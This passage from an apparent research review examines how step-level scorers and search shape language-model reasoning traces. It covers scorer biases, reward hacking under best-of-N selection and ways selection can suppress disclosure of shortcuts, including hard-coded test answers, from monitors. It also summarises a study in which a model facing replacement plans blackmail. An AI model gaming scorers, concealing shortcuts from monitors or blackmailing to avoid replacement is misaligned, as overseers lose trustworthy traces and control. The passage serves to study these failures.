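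The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger model might have learned more mathematics from the same scores. Still, rephrasing ordinary traces in the first stage lowered Skywork scores by only 0.02, while rephrasing traces from a model trained on those scores in the third stage lowered them by 0.169. The larger scorer used in the first stage may explain part of the difference. But a scorer may well be insensitive to style in ordinary text and still give higher scores to the particular phrasings that optimisation finds.

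### Are they "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues argue that step scorers pick up local features, such as whether a single step is correct, but miss properties of the whole solution, such as whether it makes progress on the problem. This explanation fits the evidence better than their broader conclusion that current step scorers are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. In their tests, changing a detail in the question but keeping the old solution, for example by putting Jeff's work 8 miles away instead of 3, lowered the Qwen score by 0.85 on average, even though the solution read just as fluently. The scorer built by Lightman and colleagues also beat majority voting, which would have been unlikely if it responded only to fluency.

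Scorers also make more serious mistakes on unusual answers. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sampled many solutions to each problem and found that the highest-scoring wrong answer usually appeared fewer than five times, while common wrong answers rarely scored highest. They suspect that the scorers had seen too few unusual answers in training. In their tests, choosing answers by score did worse than majority voting on easy problems but better on hard ones.

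### Padding, order and confident words

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five step scorers on 4,687 solutions. They planted errors in about half of the solutions they generated so they could measure how closely scores tracked correctness. They then changed solutions in three ways that should not affect correctness. They added steps that restated or rechecked earlier work, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, and inserted words such as "clearly" and "by definition".

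The confident words had little effect. They lowered the correlation between score and correctness by no more than 0.02, from starting values of 0.10 to 0.43 depending on the scorer. Padding had more effect, raising the Qwen scorer's result by over a tenth for 47.6 per cent of solutions. Reordering the steps affected Math-Shepherd most, lowering its correlation from 0.38 to 0.23. Some of that drop may be justified, because human checkers found that 11.3 per cent of a sample of reordered solutions no longer made sense.

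The effect of padding on the Qwen scorer seems to contradict Tiwari and colleagues, who found that extra words changed nothing. They had made existing steps wordier, however, while Shihab and colleagues added new ones. The rule for combining step scores also matters. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds *m* steps with an average of ū, the overall average changes by

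m/(k + m) × (ū − r̄).

Suppose a solution has four steps with an average score of 0.70. Adding two steps that only restate earlier ones, each scoring 0.95, raises the average to about 0.78, although the solution is no better. Under the minimum rule, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, adding steps can never raise the score.

Shihab and Afrin (2026) later tested whether padding could even make a wrong solution score higher than a correct one. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, they started from correct solutions and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the score. They used a quality-diversity search, which keeps the most damaging edit in each of many categories instead of only the most damaging one overall, and so shows how many kinds of failure a scorer has. Their 25 categories combined five types of edit with five sizes.

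The search found 44 such edits against the Qwen scorer with averaged scores and one with the minimum rule. The largest increase under averaging was 0.294. A control experiment traced the increases to padding. Changing the answer never raised the score by itself, but adding enough high-scoring steps could more than offset the drop it caused. About 17 per cent of the problems had at least one successful edit, and fewer than 4 per cent had one that raised the score by more than 0.1. On harder problems the minimum rule protected less well, with 19 successful edits against 41 for averaging, though none raised the score by more than 0.020. A scorer from another developer, RLHFlow, was vulnerable to hundreds of edits under both rules, but the largest gain was only 0.005.

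Retraining the Qwen scorer on the edits it had failed on cut the share of problems with a successful edit from 14.8 per cent to between 3.7 and 7.4 per cent, and the largest gain from 0.333 to about 0.2, on problems kept out of the retraining. Randomly chosen edits worked at least as well for retraining as those from the search. Shihab and Afrin also proved that the share of categories repaired does not limit how severe the worst remaining failure can be, because that failure may be in a category the search missed. In a simulation with 576 categories, repairing 96 per cent of them left a failure 62 per cent as severe as the original worst.

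Reward models that score complete answers also have length and style biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five such models. An older one favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, favoured short answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also scored text typical of particular language models somewhat higher or lower. This last bias should matter less in step-level search, where the candidates usually come from a single model.

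### Hedges, corrections and admissions

An honest trace may contain doubts, a mistake and its correction, or an admission that the answer is a guess. Each could lower the trace's score, but the evidence for these effects differs.

Reward models for complete answers penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6 per cent on average. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) had found a similar pattern two years earlier, with average rewards of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident phrases and −1.86 for hedges. Human raters did not favour confident phrases either, but they marked hedges down.

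Step scorers may not share this bias, because they learn from labels for correctness rather than from people's preferences between answers. In the closest test, adding confident words barely moved the scores, but none of these studies added hedges to individual steps. Step scorers could still pick up the bias from their training labels, since developers often use a language model to judge the steps. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that such judges penalise hedges severely. In one comparison, a judge preferred the stronger of two models 58.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers added expressions of certainty or doubt to the stronger model's answers, the figure fell to 22.8 per cent.

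Corrections are the only feature whose effect on step scorers has been measured directly. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer, one in which every step was correct and one in which the model made a mistake and then fixed it. The table shows how often three scorers classified the solutions as correct.

| Scorer | No mistakes | Mistake, then correction |
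|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The usual way of labelling steps helps to explain these drops. The people who labelled PRM800K stopped at the first error, so the scorer's training data had no examples of recovery after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formalises this as a rule that every continuation of a trace with an error counts as erroneous. A scorer trained that way is meant to give corrected traces low scores. Math-Shepherd's drop is more surprising because its labels come from rollouts, which should give credit to a trace that can still recover. One possible reason is that the models that produced its training data rarely corrected themselves.

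A different labelling rule can avoid this penalty. Yang and colleagues had a language model label 1.7 million examples, counting a step as correct if it fixes an earlier mistake or starts a new and valid approach. A scorer trained on these labels chose a correct solution from 64 candidates for 81.6 per cent of MATH problems, compared with 77.8 per cent for the next best scorer.

*Stop Summation* (2025), by contrast, reports that step scorers gave "thinking" steps much higher rewards than other steps during training, and that the model learned to write more of them and fewer solution steps. This is compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues if scorers reward the language of reflection but penalise the mistakes that real reflection uncovers. A search using such a scorer would favour traces in which the model says it is checking its work and finds nothing wrong. None of the experiments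 discussed here tests that prediction.

No one appears to have measured how step scorers treat admissions of a guess or a leaked answer. The score would probably depend on how the scorer's training data was labelled. Consider the step "The answer key gives 180, so the group pays 180." A person labelling steps for correctness might reject it because it shows no calculation. A rollout label would probably be high if the key were right, because a model continuing from that step would nearly always finish with 180, and low if the key were wrong. Researchers could test this directly by comparing the scores of paired traces that differ only in whether they contain the admission.

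A hint in the question might also influence the scorer. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then ranked the wrong answer first between 24 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. These models again scored complete answers, but a step scorer with the same weakness would favour traces that follow a misleading hint, whether or not they mention it.

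### Scorers that reason before judging

One response to these weaknesses is to have the scorer write a critique before its verdict. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to analyse a step in words, write and run a short program to verify it, and give a verdict. They tested it on ProcessBench, using an F1 score that combines performance on flawed and flawless solutions. A scorer trained on the same data to answer only yes or no reached 60.0. The reasoning scorer reached 75.2 with one attempt per step and 80.5 with a vote over eight attempts. Most of the gain came from the written reasoning, since a version without code scored 78.8 with the same number of votes. The scorer improved mainly at finding erroneous steps.

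The advantage over the best ordinary scorers is smaller. The Qwen scorer from the earlier tests reached 73.5 on the same benchmark, though it needed about 15 times as much training data. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also found that scorers that reason need fewer labels. Its scorer used 1 per cent of the labels in PRM800K and still outperformed an ordinary scorer trained on all of them. It also led outside mathematics, by 8 per cent on science questions and 4.5 per cent on programming.

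General-purpose models without this extra training were less reliable. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words in the instructions could move the F1 score by 3 to 4 points, and that some models looped until they ran out of space without giving a verdict. In tests by Shihab and colleagues, however, a small general-purpose model was steadier than the step scorers. Padding, reordering and confident words each lowered its correlation with correctness by at most 0.014, although its correlation before these changes was lower than that of four of the five step scorers.

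Written checks can themselves be unfaithful. Khalifa and colleagues trained on checks whose verdicts matched the human labels, and they acknowledge that some of these checks may have reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. Even a perfectly accurate check, with or without code, would not show whether the 180 came from the leaked key.

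## How hard does step-by-step selection push on a trace?

How much a scorer's errors affect the delivered trace depends on how strongly the search acts on the scores. Selection pressure is how far selection moves the distribution of delivered traces away from what the model would write unaided. Researchers usually express it as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each delivered trace, they divide its probability with selection by its probability without it, take the natural logarithm of the result, and average over the delivered traces. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. At 1 nat, selection has made the delivered traces about 2.7 times as likely, on a geometric average.

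### Choosing among whole traces

For best-of-N, a short calculation gives the divergence. Rank every trace the model could write for a question by its score, and let *u* be the probability that an unaided trace scores lower than a given one. For an unaided trace, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-N delivers the highest of N such draws, which has the density N·u^(N−1). With N = 4, a trace at the very top becomes four times as likely as before, and a trace at the median half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the delivered traces gives

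KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and still only 3.6 nats for best-of-100, because the logarithm grows so slowly.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Perfect selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice in N attempts. Long traces usually meet this condition, but single steps may not. Four attempts at the first step of the ticket problem could easily include "Six tickets cost 6 × 40 = 240 euros" twice.

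### Choosing at every step

Step-level search repeats the selection at each step. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied a version that samples K blocks of fixed length, keeps the best one and continues from it. They bound its divergence from above by the best-of-K formula multiplied by the number of blocks. The same bound applies if each block is a reasoning step and the search keeps only the best prefix at each step.

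For a ten-step trace, best-of-4 samples four complete traces, or 40 steps. Greedy selection with four candidates per step also samples 40 steps. The limit on the divergence is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and 6.4 nats for greedy selection. Best-of-N would need almost 1,600 complete traces before its limit reached 6.4 nats.

For example, suppose the scorer always scores steps in a certain style higher than other steps, and the model uses that style half the time, independently at each step. The table compares the three ways of producing a trace. For best-of-4, it assumes that the trace with the most steps in that style is selected.

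| | Unaided | Best-of-4 | Four candidates at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Limit on divergence | 0 | 0.64 nats | 6.4 nats |
| Average number of steps in the favoured style | 5.0 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| Chance that all ten steps have the favoured style | 0.1% | 0.4% | 52% |

The last row follows from simple probabilities. An unaided trace has the favoured style in all ten steps with probability 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. Best-of-4 picks from four complete traces, so it can return such a trace at most four times as often. In greedy selection, a step lacks the favoured style only if all four candidates lack it, which happens one time in 16. All ten steps therefore have the style with probability (15/16)¹⁰, or 52 per cent.

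To produce all-favoured traces as often as greedy selection does, best-of-N would have to sample about 760 complete traces. For a trace of 20 steps, greedy selection would still produce an all-favoured trace 28 per cent of the time, and best-of-N would need roughly 337,000 traces to match it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains this exponential growth with the law of large numbers. When a trace's total score is the sum of many parts, good and bad parts tend to cancel, so nearly all long traces score close to the average. Selecting block by block avoids this because the good parts don't all have to occur together by chance in a single sample.

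The gain in score grows more slowly than the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) shows that the gain has an upper limit proportional to the square root of the divergence, if extreme scores are rare enough in unaided text. Ten times the divergence therefore allows about 3.2 times the gain. In the example, greedy selection adds 4.4 favoured steps to the average trace, about 2.7 times the 1.6 that best-of-4 adds.

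The example assumes that style decides every choice. If style decided only half of the choices and chance decided the rest, each step would have the favoured style with probability 0.72. A trace with the favoured style at every step would occur 3.7 per cent of the time, still nearly 40 times as often as without selection. A weak but consistent preference can therefore change a long trace considerably.

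Published figures for real systems are also upper limits on divergence, not measurements. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applied blockwise selection to dialogue in blocks of 16 tokens. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates per block, the limit was 2.9, 9.4, 18.1 and 27.7 nats. Over the same range, the lowest of the rewards it was trying to raise went from 0.68 to only 1.27. Mudgal and colleagues kept their own comparisons below 10 nats because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that point. For greedy selection among four candidates, the upper limit reaches 10 nats after 16 steps, and modern reasoning traces are often much longer.

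The pressure's effect on the text depends on what the scorer rewards. In the example it made a rare pattern common, but it can also remove rare patterns. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) modelled reasoning as a chain of steps, some of which the model takes often and others rarely. They proved that a scorer trained to predict correctness gives most credit to the common paths, because those solve most problems. For example, comparing 3.9 with 3.11 digit by digit gives the right answer, but the same shortcut can't decide whether 0.8 + 3.1 exceeds 2.11 + 1.0. A search that always prefers the common path loses the calculation needed for the harder question. Bu and colleagues do not claim that the result applies directly to large models. Real scorers also err in the other direction. Li, Cao and colleagues found that the highest-scoring wrong answers were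 usually rare ones.

### How noise leads to wrong steps

Strong pressure would be harmless if the scores were exact. Joo and Klabjan proved a lower bound on how often greedy selection fails when the scores are inexact. They call a prefix viable if at least one continuation of it reaches the correct answer. They model a prefix's score as its true value, plus a fixed bias of limited size, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ that is independent for each candidate. Selection fails at a step if some non-viable candidate outscores every viable one.

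Suppose there are *v* viable and *m* non-viable candidates. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise. The proof chooses a cutoff λ and considers one way in which selection can fail:

1. The noise of every viable candidate stays below λ. This has probability Φ(λ/σ)^v, where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value.
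2. The noise of at least one non-viable candidate exceeds Γ + λ, which is enough to overcome the largest possible lead. This has probability 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^m.

If both happen, the top score belongs to a non-viable prefix. The two events are independent, so

P(failure) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^v × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^m].

This holds for any λ, so the best limit comes from the λ that makes the right-hand side largest.

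With 2 viable candidates, 6 non-viable ones, and a gap Γ of one noise unit (Γ = σ), the best cutoff is about a quarter of a noise unit. The noise on both viable candidates stays below this cutoff with probability 0.599² = 0.358. The noise on at least one of the six others exceeds 1.25 units with probability 1 − 0.894⁶ = 0.488. The product is 0.175, so greedy selection fails at least 17.5 per cent of the time.

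These failures compound because a non-viable prefix has, by definition, no correct continuation, so the search must choose correctly at every step. If the same conditions hold for ten steps, the probability that its prefix is still viable is at most 0.825¹⁰, or about 15 per cent. The general form of the theorem also includes cases in which the model offers no viable candidate, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N if each of the N candidates is viable with probability *p*.

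The next table gives the same limit for other conditions. With a beam of *w* prefixes, the search can lose every viable candidate only if at least *w* non-viable ones exceed the cutoff.

| Candidates | Gap in noise units | Prefixes kept | Failure per step, at least | Failure over ten steps, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 viable, 6 non-viable | 1 | 1 | 17.5% | 85% |
| 2 viable, 6 non-viable | 2 | 1 | 3.5% | 30% |
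| 2 viable, 6 non-viable | 1 | 2 | 6.6% | 50% |
| 4 viable, 12 non-viable | 1 | 1 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 2 viable, 14 non-viable | 1 | 1 | 29.8% | 97% |

Halving the noise helps most, and keeping a second prefix also helps a great deal. Enlarging the pool of candidates lowers the limit if the number of viable candidates doubles along with the rest, but raises it sharply if all the extra candidates are non-viable, because each one could score well by chance.

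### How far the theorem reaches

Search can still do better than no search despite this limit. Suppose the two viable candidates are equally good and the other six are each one noise unit worse. The actual failure rate is then about 39 per cent per step, more than twice the guaranteed minimum. But a random choice among the eight would fail 75 per cent of the time, so the scorer cuts failures by almost half.

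Read literally, the definition of viability makes nearly every prefix viable, because a model can always write that it made a mistake and start again, even after the step about paying for 5.75 tickets. The theorem describes practice better if "viable" means the model has a reasonable chance of recovering, but then a wrong choice is no longer strictly irreversible. Models that often correct themselves should lose less to a bad step than the ten-step figures suggest.

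Joo and Klabjan also assume that scores become no noisier as a trace gets longer, and there is evidence for this. *PRM-BAS* (2025), which applies step-level search to problems with images, found that its scorer had the highest training error on early steps, when it had little context. It therefore starts with a wide beam and narrows it as the trace grows. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a trace but 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was lower still on most types of problem that the scorer had not seen in training. Greedy selection thus uses the least reliable scores for its earliest choices, which it can't undo.

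The least realistic assumption is that noise is independent across candidates, because a scorer that overrates one phrasing will probably overrate every candidate that uses it. Joo and Klabjan treat such shared errors separately and give them as a reason for using a more varied beam.

They also tested noise directly by adding random errors to the scores in an ordinary step-level beam search on 100 mathematics problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy by 12.7 per cent of its original value, and a standard deviation of 3 lowered it by 16.9 per cent. The smallest amount of noise they tried slightly improved accuracy. These losses are far smaller than the greedy limits in the table. The search kept several prefixes at a time, and the model may have recovered from some bad steps.

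### When more candidates stop helping

If extra candidates bring more lucky scores, there may be a point beyond which a larger pool does harm. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculated where it lies for the hardest case, with exactly one correct candidate among *n*. The correct candidate gets a single noisy score. The best of the *n* − 1 incorrect ones gets the highest of many, which exceeds their true value by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) on average. If the correct candidate is better by Δ, this bonus outweighs its advantage once the pool grows beyond

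n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The exponential makes the size of the useful pool very sensitive to the quality of the scorer. The pool has fewer than 3 candidates when the advantage equals one noise unit, about 8 at two units, and about 91 at three.

The assumption of one correct candidate corresponds to the last row of the previous table, where only non-viable candidates are added. If the model instead produces correct candidates at a steady rate, a larger pool contains more of them, and the search may keep improving well beyond n̂. Dalal and colleagues therefore call their figure a cautious estimate.

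They compared two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One was a step scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data, and the other was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that generated it. The search kept *k* prefixes and generated *k* continuations of each, so raising *k* from 1 to 4 increased the pool from 1 to 16 candidates.

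| Model | Change in accuracy with perplexity | Change in accuracy with the step scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

Perplexity thus either failed to improve accuracy or reduced it, while the step scorer improved it for every model. The results fit the theory, but they don't test its central prediction for step scorers, because accuracy was still highest at the widest beam Dalal and colleagues had the compute to run. They also compared the search with a single unselected trace. Best-of-N is a more demanding comparison because it also uses extra computation.

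### Search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) made such a comparison in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, between step-level beam search and independently sampling the same number of complete traces. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished trace is correct. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of scorer, a step scorer and a value model, which forecasts success.

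Search was clearly better when each method delivered one trace. On school-level word problems, step scores raised coverage by more than 20 per cent. The advantage was gone by 16 traces, and at 32 search was about 5 per cent behind. On MATH, search with a value model fell behind at 4 traces and trailed by about 20 per cent at 32. Search fell behind even though it considered eight candidate steps for every prefix it kept, and so had much more text to choose from.

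The table shows the difference in coverage between search and independent sampling on MATH for one of the two models. The problems in the last row were harder than any in the training data.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 trace | Value model, 32 traces | Step scorer, 1 trace | Step scorer, 32 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6% | −3.1% | +8.5% | −11.6% |
| Level 3 | +21.3% | −15.6% | +12.1% | −42.5% |
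| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0% | −23.9% | +2.5% | −37.8% |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2% | −32.8% | +5.0% | −39.1% |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues then sampled several continuations from each prefix and checked whether any reached the correct answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches guided by a value model, the language model had written at least one prefix that could still succeed, but the search had discarded every such prefix. In the rest, it had written no such prefix.

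Another of their tests suggests that the errors were not just independent noise. They replaced strict ranking with a random choice weighted by the scores. Even when the choice was almost uniform, the search kept a usable prefix more often than under strict ranking, by 6.1 per cent on MATH and 11.2 per cent on problems of an unfamiliar difficulty. If better prefixes scored higher on average and the errors were independent, strict ranking would do at least as well as random choice. A likely explanation is that the top-scoring prefixes resembled one another and failed together.

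Coverage favours independent sampling, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. It matters directly when a program can check every answer, as in formal proofs. Under either method, a user who receives only one trace also depends on an imperfect scorer to make the final choice. The step scorers may also have been unusually weak, because Yu and colleagues found missing and noisy labels in the scorers' training data.

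The differences are smaller when comparing the single answer each method returns. Joo and Klabjan tested ordinary step-level beam search against best-of-N in 16 combinations of model, benchmark and budget. Search was less accurate in nine, more accurate in five and equal in two, mostly by small margins. With the larger budget, it beat best-of-N on all four benchmarks for one of the two models, Phi-3.5-mini. The theorem would suggest the greatest danger for the weaker model, which Phi-3.5-mini was on most of the benchmarks. The beam was 16 prefixes wide in those runs, which probably offset some of the noise.

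Cinquin and colleagues also found that more selection pressure at each step did not help. When they raised the number of candidates in greedy selection from 6 to 20, the upper limit on the divergence per step more than doubled, from 0.96 to 2.05 nats, but average accuracy went from 71.6 to 71.2 per cent. A variant that kept sampling until a better score seemed unlikely to justify the extra computation did no better. The model could solve more problems than this, since at least one of eight independent traces was correct on 79.8 per cent of them.

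Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, found that beam search with a step scorer did not consistently beat methods without one on long reasoning traces. They attribute this to the expected quality of steps, which either peaks and then declines or declines from the start. They did better than both ordinary beam search and the methods without a scorer by stopping the search when the scores suggested that the peak had passed. The decline in step quality is compatible with the finding that scores become more reliable towards the end of a trace, because late steps can be worse and still be scored more accurately.

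### The rise and fall of best-of-N

Selecting among too many whole traces can also lower quality. Suppose that a trace's true quality equals its score percentile, except in the top 5 per cent, where the scorer is wrong and the quality is zero. A single trace then has an average quality of 0.45. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.62, because it usually picks a good trace from below the top 5 per cent. Best-of-50 almost always picks one from the top 5 per cent, so average quality falls to 0.07 even as the average score of the selected trace keeps rising.

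Step-level search reaches such a region with less sampling. If the scorer misjudges the 5 per cent of candidates it scores highest at every step, best-of-4 applied once has a 19 per cent chance of choosing one of them. Applied at each of ten steps, it has an 87 per cent chance of choosing at least one.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem about the shape of this curve. As selection becomes stronger, average true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This allows four patterns:

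- steady improvement
- improvement followed by decline, which they call reward hacking
- decline followed by improvement
- steady decline

The theorem assumes that stronger selection shifts probability towards higher scores in a regular way. Specifically, the density must be strictly totally positive of order 2, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to selection strength must be continuous and increase with the score. Best-of-N satisfies these conditions. Steady improvement is one of the patterns the theorem permits, so it does not make a decline inevitable, even though Khalaf and colleagues title it "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

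The theorem is also too broad as stated, since it covers any true quality that is bounded and never negative. If quality at score percentile *u* is 13u − 23u² + 12u³, it rises, falls and rises again as *u* increases. Average quality is then 1.83 for one sample, 1.97 for two, 1.88 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred, so the curve changes direction twice. The result holds if quality changes direction at most once along the score scale, as it does when a scorer is reliable everywhere except at the top. It does not cover step-level search, in which every choice changes the candidates available later.

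Khalaf and colleagues produced the rise and fall experimentally. They took 60,000 responses by a small model to one prompt and made the scores misleading only at the top. Quality rose with the number of samples and then collapsed. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels reversed, and applied them to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Some of these reward models produced the same curve. Others were misleading from the start, so any selection reduced quality. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the benefit of best-of-N depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

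### Lost accuracy and lost faithfulness

All of these experiments measure whether answers are correct or score well on a trusted reward model, not whether the traces reflect how the model reached its answers. Under Joo and Klabjan's theorem, a prefix that copies 180 from the leaked answer key is viable, so a search that steered every trace towards the key would count as a complete success.

The divergence calculation does not depend on correctness, so it applies equally to a search that favours traces without hedges or admissions. However, it limits only the size of the change, not its direction. Cinquin and colleagues come closest to describing the delivered text. The final solutions from their tree searches had fewer steps and fewer tokens than those from best-of-N. They did not report what kinds of passage had disappeared, which could have been repetition, abandoned attempts or information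 that a monitor would need.

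## Can selection change faithfulness when the model itself does not change?

Search changes which traces reach the reader, though not how well a particular trace reflects the model's computation. It can therefore make the traces readers see more or less faithful on average while the model stays the same. Much of the evidence on how this might happen is indirect and comes from experiments in which researchers edited, replaced or resampled steps for other reasons.

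### The fixed-weights argument

The model learns nothing from search because its weights stay fixed. It also can't see which steps the program rejected and adjust, because those steps don't appear in the surviving trace. Even after a scorer has rejected a thousand candid traces, the model is as likely as before to write a candid one for the next question.

A model's activations as it processes a text depend only on its weights and the text. If a search assembles ten steps that the model could also have written unaided, the activations on those steps and the probability of each possible answer are the same in both cases. Cutting the trace short or intervening on the model's activations would also have the same effects.

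If the search program first selects a trace and the model then writes one answer, search does not change the probability of that answer given the prompt and the trace. The ideal monitor defined by Anwar and colleagues uses this probability to calculate how often the outputs the model might produce after a given trace have the property of interest. Its result for any single trace therefore stays correct under search.

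The points above apply to individual traces. Selection changes how common each kind of trace is, so it can change the disclosure rate and a monitor's average gain from reading traces.

### When the program ranks the answer too

Even for a single trace, the argument fails if the program ranks traces together with their answers. Best-of-N usually does this, and so does beam search when the last step states the answer. The argument holds if the search covers only the thinking passage and the model then writes its answer once, with no further selection.

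Suppose that, after a given trace, a model writes an honest program 90 per cent of the time and one that hard-codes the test answers 10 per cent of the time. The honest programs pass the visible tests half the time, and the hard-coded ones always pass. If the system delivers only programs that pass, 100 attempts yield on average 45 honest programs and 10 hard-coded ones. The chance that a delivered program is hard-coded is therefore about 18 per cent, up from 10 per cent without selection, although the model and the trace are the same. Even a monitor with a perfect model of the program writer would underestimate this risk if it didn't account for the selection.

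The effect is small when the trace already determines the answer. After "25 per cent of 240 is 60", the model will almost always write 180. The effect can be large when a short plan precedes a long program, because the plan leaves many choices open.

### Filtering

Selection can also change the mix of traces. Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's traces solve the problem honestly, 10 per cent take a shortcut and disclose it, and 10 per cent take a shortcut without disclosing it. The search keeps honest traces and undisclosed shortcuts with the same probability, 0.6, because they look alike. It keeps a disclosed shortcut with probability only 0.1, because the scorer treats the admission as missing work. Out of 100 traces, the search keeps 48 honest ones, 1 disclosed shortcut and 6 undisclosed ones. The last column of the table shows the reverse case, in which the scorer rates disclosed shortcuts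 above undisclosed ones.

| | Written by the model | Delivered if the scorer penalises admissions | Delivered if the scorer favours admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest traces | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| Disclosed shortcuts | 10% | 2% | 11% |
| Undisclosed shortcuts | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| All shortcuts | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Disclosure rate | 50% | 14% | 86% |

The first search lowers the disclosure rate from 50 to 14 per cent and raises the share of delivered traces with undisclosed shortcuts from 10 to 10.9 per cent. A developer who tracked only the number of shortcuts would miss this and count both searches as equal improvements.

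The disclosure rate depends on the scorer only through the ratio of two survival probabilities:

odds of disclosure after selection = odds before × (survival of disclosed shortcuts ÷ survival of undisclosed shortcuts).

In the example, even odds become 1 to 6. The formula doesn't include the survival of honest traces, so a scorer's effect on disclosure can't be inferred from its skill at recognising honest work. A mild preference can also compound if the scorer rereads the admission in every round. With a ratio of 0.8 per round, ten rounds would lower a disclosure rate of 50 per cent to about 10 per cent.

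These survival probabilities are invented, but a simulation by Bu and colleagues shows that repeated selection can nearly eliminate a minority of valid traces. In their small artificial model of reasoning, rare routes made up 27 per cent of the valid traces for the target task. Choosing the best of 15 candidates at every step, with a scorer that estimated the chance of success, reduced their share to 0.9 per cent. On a second, non-target task, the same method raised rare valid routes from 1.1 to 36.8 per cent of all traces. The direction of the effect in this model therefore depended on how the scorer's preferences matched the task.

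A model may also restate what the search has just discarded. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured this by resampling a sentence, and any later sentence with the same meaning, until the content stopped reappearing. In their test scenario, the model was an office assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and has access to compromising emails about the executive responsible. Statements of a plan to use the emails were hard to remove, and removing them had a large effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision.

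If admissions of a shortcut are like the plans, a search will either fail to suppress them or change the behaviour along with the text. If they are like the statements about self-preservation, a search could easily remove them without changing the behaviour. An admission that doesn't cause the behaviour can still be useful to a reader, because it may be a sign of that behaviour.

Removing the mention of a hint may also leave its influence in place. For each of 40 multiple-choice questions, Macar and colleagues collected a trace in which a model followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They then added longer and longer portions of each trace to a prompt without the suggestion. The suggested answer usually became gradually more likely as the portion grew, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint biases many small choices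 about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. A search that discards every step naming the professor could therefore keep a trace that the suggestion shaped throughout.

The same study found that the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in traces written with the hint. Some step scorers give lower scores to traces with visible corrections, so they might give higher scores to traces more strongly influenced by the hint. This is a conjecture, because the study's figure compares prompts with and without a hint, while a search compares candidates for the same prompt.

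### Continuing from a chosen prefix

Step-level search also affects what the model writes next, because each new step continues from the prefix that the program kept. After several rounds, the prefix may be one the model would rarely have produced unaided. The selected steps help produce the answer if the model reasons from them, but if it doesn't rely on them, they stay in the trace as reasoning that contributed little to the answer.

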